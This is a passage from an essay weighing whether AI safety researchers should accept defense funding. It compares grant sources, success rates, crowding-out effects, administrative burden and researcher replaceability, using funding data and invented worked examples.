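| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Anyone who posts a public proposal |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Individuals, new organizations and new projects |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, although some money is counted twice because these funders also give to each other. DARPA's whole budget, for all technologies, is $4.3 billion. But about $710 million of the private total comes from the six funders that had no open call for safety research. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research, so a professor it has never heard of can't count on getting any of its billion dollars.

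Open competitions are crowded. A new initiative called grantmaking.ai split $1 million among 33 of its 581 applicants, and a fund for research on corrigibility (making AI systems accept correction) chose eight out of more than 100. The grantmaking.ai awards averaged about $30,000, so it would take about 50 of them to replace one award in AI Forge's second round, which is worth about $1.5 million.

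The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers bigger sums through the Alignment Project, which it runs with charities, companies and other governments. AISI funded 60 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries (AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*), so the success rate was at most 7.5%. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. An earlier AISI program, on protecting infrastructure and other essential systems, was about as competitive, with 20 awards of up to £200,000 from over 300 applications (AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*).

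American researchers have fewer civilian options from their own government. In 2023 the NSF opened a call with Open Philanthropy for research on safe machine learning (NSF, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). The NSF announced $10.9 million in awards, but the last deadline passed in January 2024. Its current program on interpretability and control is AI Forge, which it runs with DARPA. This follows the White House's AI Action Plan, which called for a DARPA-led program in collaboration with the NSF and a civilian standards center (quoted in DARPA, 2026). A researcher who wants NSF money for this work but no military money now has to use the NSF's general computer science programs.

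AI companies also pay for outside safety research. Mercor, which sells training data, has committed $5 million for researchers at institutions in the US and UK. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of multiple AI agents, but that call closed in August.

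Someone who refuses defense money on principle may also object to some of this money. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon support the Alignment Project, and all three supply AI to the Pentagon. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, but it doesn't accept applications.

Some labs raise large sums without a defense agency among their main backers. FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety lab, received commitments of over $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main backers include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF.

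### The limited-pool argument

Suppose civilian funders will spend a fixed amount on safety research. If a lab refuses $1.5 million from DARPA and wins $1.5 million from a charity instead, the lab is no worse off, but another safety team misses out on the charity's money. If DARPA then spends the refused money on something other than safety, total funding for safety research falls by $1.5 million. According to this *limited-pool argument*, the loss from a refusal may fall on a team that had no say in it.

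Civilian funders might reply that their budgets aren't fixed, and that they would find more money if they had to turn away good proposals. SFF expected to give $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round, but recommended $63 million. A second donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supplied $29 million of that, but the original donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, still gave more than $28 million himself. The Alignment Project also grew, from £15 million at its launch in July 2025 to £27 million when it made its first awards the following February. In both cases, the money may have come because the proposals were good, or because donors had become richer or more worried about AI.

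Funders don't always expand when there is demand, though. When the Alignment Project announced its first awards, the British government said a second round would follow (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). AISI now says on the project's website that it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants (AISI's *The Alignment Project*). Reviewers for grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 projects, and the fund had money for 33. If all the winners were among the 91, 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. Funding those at the same average grant size would have cost less than $1.8 million, a tiny sum for Coefficient. Nobody seems to have checked how many of them found money elsewhere.

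Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting good proposals too. It says that staff time is the main limit on doing more, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. This doesn't refute the limited-pool argument, but it makes staff time the main limit. If a lab refuses defense money and asks Coefficient to replace it, a grantmaker has to investigate the lab and may not get to another applicant. A lab that Coefficient already knows takes less time to investigate. Coefficient recently approved $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation.

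The argument is therefore weakest for a famous lab that wants a large grant, because the biggest funder has money to spend and wants its strongest grantees to expand. It is stronger for a small university team that depends on open competitions, where someone else would almost certainly have used the money.

### When defense money drives other money away

Accepting a defense grant can also change what civilian funders do. If a charity sees DARPA paying for research on AI control, it may decide that the topic has enough money and give its next grant to something else. Economists call this *crowding out*, and if it is complete, the defense award does not increase the topic's total funding.

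Some funders' rules encourage this. AISI's Challenge Fund, which offers academics and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 per project, asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (AISI). A team that already has defense money for the same project would struggle to say that truthfully.

DARPA wants AI Forge to make difficult research less risky so that leading AI companies will invest in it. There is no sign yet that philanthropists are leaving the topic to DARPA. Coefficient's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a lab known for its work on AI control. But they might have recommended more if AI Forge didn't exist, so DARPA's money could still be displacing some philanthropic funding.

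An invented example combines these effects. Three safety labs, Ash, Birch and Cedar, would do research worth 10, 8 and 6 with a grant, and nothing useful without one. A charity has two grants to give, and DARPA has offered Ash an award of the same size.

| What happens | Charity pays for | DARPA pays for | Value of the three labs' research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash accepts | Birch, Cedar | Ash | 24 |
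| Ash refuses, and DARPA's money leaves the field | Ash, Birch | none of them | 18 |
| Ash refuses, and DARPA offers the award to Cedar | Ash, Birch | Cedar | 24 |
| Ash refuses, and the charity adds a third grant | Ash, Birch, Cedar | none of them | 24 |
| Ash accepts, and the charity withdraws a grant | Birch | Ash | 18 |

When Ash refuses and nobody else adjusts, Ash still does work worth 10, but Cedar loses its grant and the field loses 6. The correct value of $T$ for Ash is therefore $10 - 6 = 4$. People at Ash may think their refusal caused no loss, because their own work continues.

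The money for the charity's third grant has to come from something else. If it would otherwise have paid for biosecurity research worth 3, adding the grant recovers only half of the loss. Likewise, when the charity withdraws a grant, it can offset some of the loss by spending the money on something else.

People who defend refusing often say that a charity would step in, and people who defend accepting often assume that it would keep giving as before. These claims don't fit together well. Suppose the charity wants all three labs to have a grant and doesn't mind who pays. It funds all three if Ash refuses, but only two if Ash accepts, which leaves one grant for biosecurity. The labs do research worth 24 either way, so DARPA's award to Ash in effect pays for biosecurity, just as the grandmother's textbook money paid for a concert. To estimate the effect of refusing, Ash would need to know what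 the charity would fund with its last grant if Ash accepted, and that may have nothing to do with AI.

### What happens to people who just miss a grant

Few researchers publicly refuse awards, but many narrowly miss them, and economists have studied what these applicants do next. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren's *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011) examines applications for standard NIH research grants between 1980 and 2000. Reviewers scored each application, and the NIH mostly funded those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff were probably about equally good, so a large difference between them afterwards would have come from the money.

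For scientists who just missed out, an NIH grant worth about $1.7 million would have led to only about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren thought this was probably because scientists who are turned down for an NIH grant find other funding.

A good AI safety lab that refuses one award will probably keep working too, at least while other money is available. If its research would be similar either way, $T$ is close to $A$. The same reasoning applies to the replacement team. If it would have found other money and done much the same research, $T_R$ is close to $R$. When both of these are true and $E$, the value of what the agency does with unused money, is zero, nearly everything in the formula cancels:

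$$\Delta \approx D - S$$

The decision then depends mainly on whether the researcher could shape the program and how refusing would affect other people. Who would get the money hardly matters, because money has little effect on what either team does.

But the NIH results can't show that a field loses nothing when money leaves it. A scientist who missed an NIH grant and won a charity's grant may have taken it from somebody else, as Ash took Cedar's. Jacob and Lefgren compared winners with losers, so a loss like Cedar's wouldn't show up as a difference between them. If every biologist had lost NIH funding at once, they couldn't all have turned to the same few charities. Paper counts are also a crude measure, because a lab can publish 14 papers on a topic other than the one it wanted to study.

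More recent work suggests that funding affects the quantity of scientists' publications more than their quality. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* reports that US labs publish more papers when they have more funding, but the average paper's citation score stays about the same. A lab that refuses an award and replaces only half of the money may therefore do equally good research but less of it, which matters if AI safety urgently needs more research.

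### How many hours does a grant take?

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of US universities and federal agencies, surveys researchers about how much time they spend on administration. In its latest survey, from 2018, researchers reported spending 44.3% of their research time on administrative requirements, or about 12 hours a week (Masucci 2025, *Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP*). The figure was 42.3% in the two earlier surveys.

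Those 12 hours include looking for the next grant as well as managing the current one. In the 2012 survey, covered in Loma Linda University's *FDP releases final version of the Faculty Burden survey* (2015), researchers spent 15.4% of their research time writing proposals, 5.7% on other work before an award, 13.6% on administration after it and 7.6% on reports. If the proportions were similar in 2018, about 4.4 of the 12 hours went to proposals and 2.2 to reports.

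More than 11,000 researchers answered the survey, and they complained about many small tasks from different agencies and offices rather than a few terrible ones, according to Licitra in *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research*. Projects took more time if they had more than one funding agency or over $500,000 a year in direct costs. A typical AI Forge project would probably exceed that amount. The burden has probably grown since 2018. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025) found that 62% of the research rules the government had introduced or substantially changed since 1991 dated from 2014 to 2024.

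Defense work can add to this. The National Academies describe the cost of complying with export controls and with rules on *controlled unclassified information*, material that isn't secret but that the government still restricts. A university may have to encrypt the files and limit who can open them, which is hardest for small universities. The burden may be small for an open basic research project and large for one that uses the military's own data. But some security rules apply to any university that gets more than $50 million a year in federal research money, so declining one DARPA award wouldn't exempt a large university from them.

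No survey seems to separate the hours that defense agencies require from the hours that civilian agencies require. DARPA's reviews and workshops suggest that its programs take more of a lead researcher's time than an ordinary NSF grant does, but the difference probably varies a lot between program managers.

Suppose a professor spends 100 hours winning a three-year defense award and then works on it for eight hours a week, 46 weeks a year. That comes to 1,104 hours of research. Four 12-hour progress reports and two 24-hour workshops each year add 288 hours over the three years. The total is 1,492 hours, about 370 times the four hours AICRAFT asked for.

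But refusing doesn't free all 1,492 hours for something different. If the professor would do the same research with a charity's money, the only time saved is on paperwork. Charities often ask for much less of it. BlueDot's applications take 15 to 45 minutes, and the GTR fund asks for a proposal of one to three pages.

Looking for a new funder can use up the time saved by refusing, though. With a 7.5% chance of success, it takes about 13 proposals on average to win one grant. At 30 hours each, that is about 400 hours, more than all the reports and workshops in the example. A strong lab would have better odds, but a researcher who has won a defense award has already spent time applying for it, so refusing before applying saves more time.

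### Whose time is worth more?

Researchers with rare skills tend to give up more valuable work when they accept a defense grant. Suppose Priya is one of a handful of people who can reliably detect when an AI model hides its abilities. A defense project would be worth 10 with her and 8 with her replacement, so she adds 2 by joining. If she refuses, she can do a civilian project worth 9 that won't happen without her. Accepting the defense money would therefore be a net loss of 7.

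Tom is a capable engineer, but either project could replace him. The defense project would be worth 9 with him and 8 with someone else, and the civilian project would be worth 6 with him and 5.5 without him. By accepting, he adds 1 and gives up 0.5. The wrong choice would reduce the total value by 7 in Priya's case and only 0.5 in Tom's, so she should think much harder about her decision.

If Priya were the only person who could make the defense project work and several others could do the civilian one, the comparison would instead favor accepting the defense grant, because her time is most valuable where she is hardest to replace. 80,000 Hours similarly advises people to look for work that suits them unusually well, since they are probably hard to replace there. Priya would also lose some of her advantage if the only civilian money was for another topic, because changing topic is hard.

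People like Priya may also be able to avoid the limited-pool problem by taking a job at an organization that has money but can't find enough qualified people. She doesn't have to displace anyone to take such a job, whereas she would compete with other teams for a grant to run her own lab. Coefficient recently gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization, and says its grantees are hiring throughout the field.

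But for a junior researcher with no other income, $T$ may be close to zero if the alternative to a defense-funded post is unemployment or a job unrelated to safety. The next table uses the earlier examples of a useful and a harmful project and changes only $T$.

| Researcher's other work | Useful project | Harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| $T = 1$ (junior, no other income) | Accept at any $p$ | Accept if $p$ is above 0.25 |
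| $T = 5$ (earlier examples) | Accept at any $p$ | Accept if $p$ is above 0.58 |
| $T = 9$ (scarce specialist) | Accept if $p$ is below 0.25 | Accept if $p$ is above 0.92 |

The specialist would probably also do better work on the defense project. If that raised $A$ from 10 to 14 in the useful example, accepting would again be better for any $p$.

At a replacement probability of 0.3, the junior researcher should accept the harmful project according to the formula, largely because the researcher has no better alternative. This is close to the older chemist's advice to George, who also needed a job, and it has the same weakness, since a person with few options is just as entitled to object to the work.

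$T$ should also include a job's effect on someone's later career, which matters most near the start. In a companion paper, Jacob and Lefgren found that an NIH postdoctoral fellowship also led to about one more paper over five years, but for these researchers, who had published less, that was a 20% increase. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that early-career medical awards in the UK had no significant effect on publications, but a large effect on how much research money the winners later raised. A young researcher who refuses a first award might therefore write just as many papers and still find it harder to get the next grant. A civilian award would probably help just as much, if the researcher could get one.

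Junior researchers may also have more alternatives than they think. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety full-time, and decides in 12 days on average. Someone with a defense offer could apply to BlueDot before answering the offer, and have a much better estimate of $T$ within two weeks.
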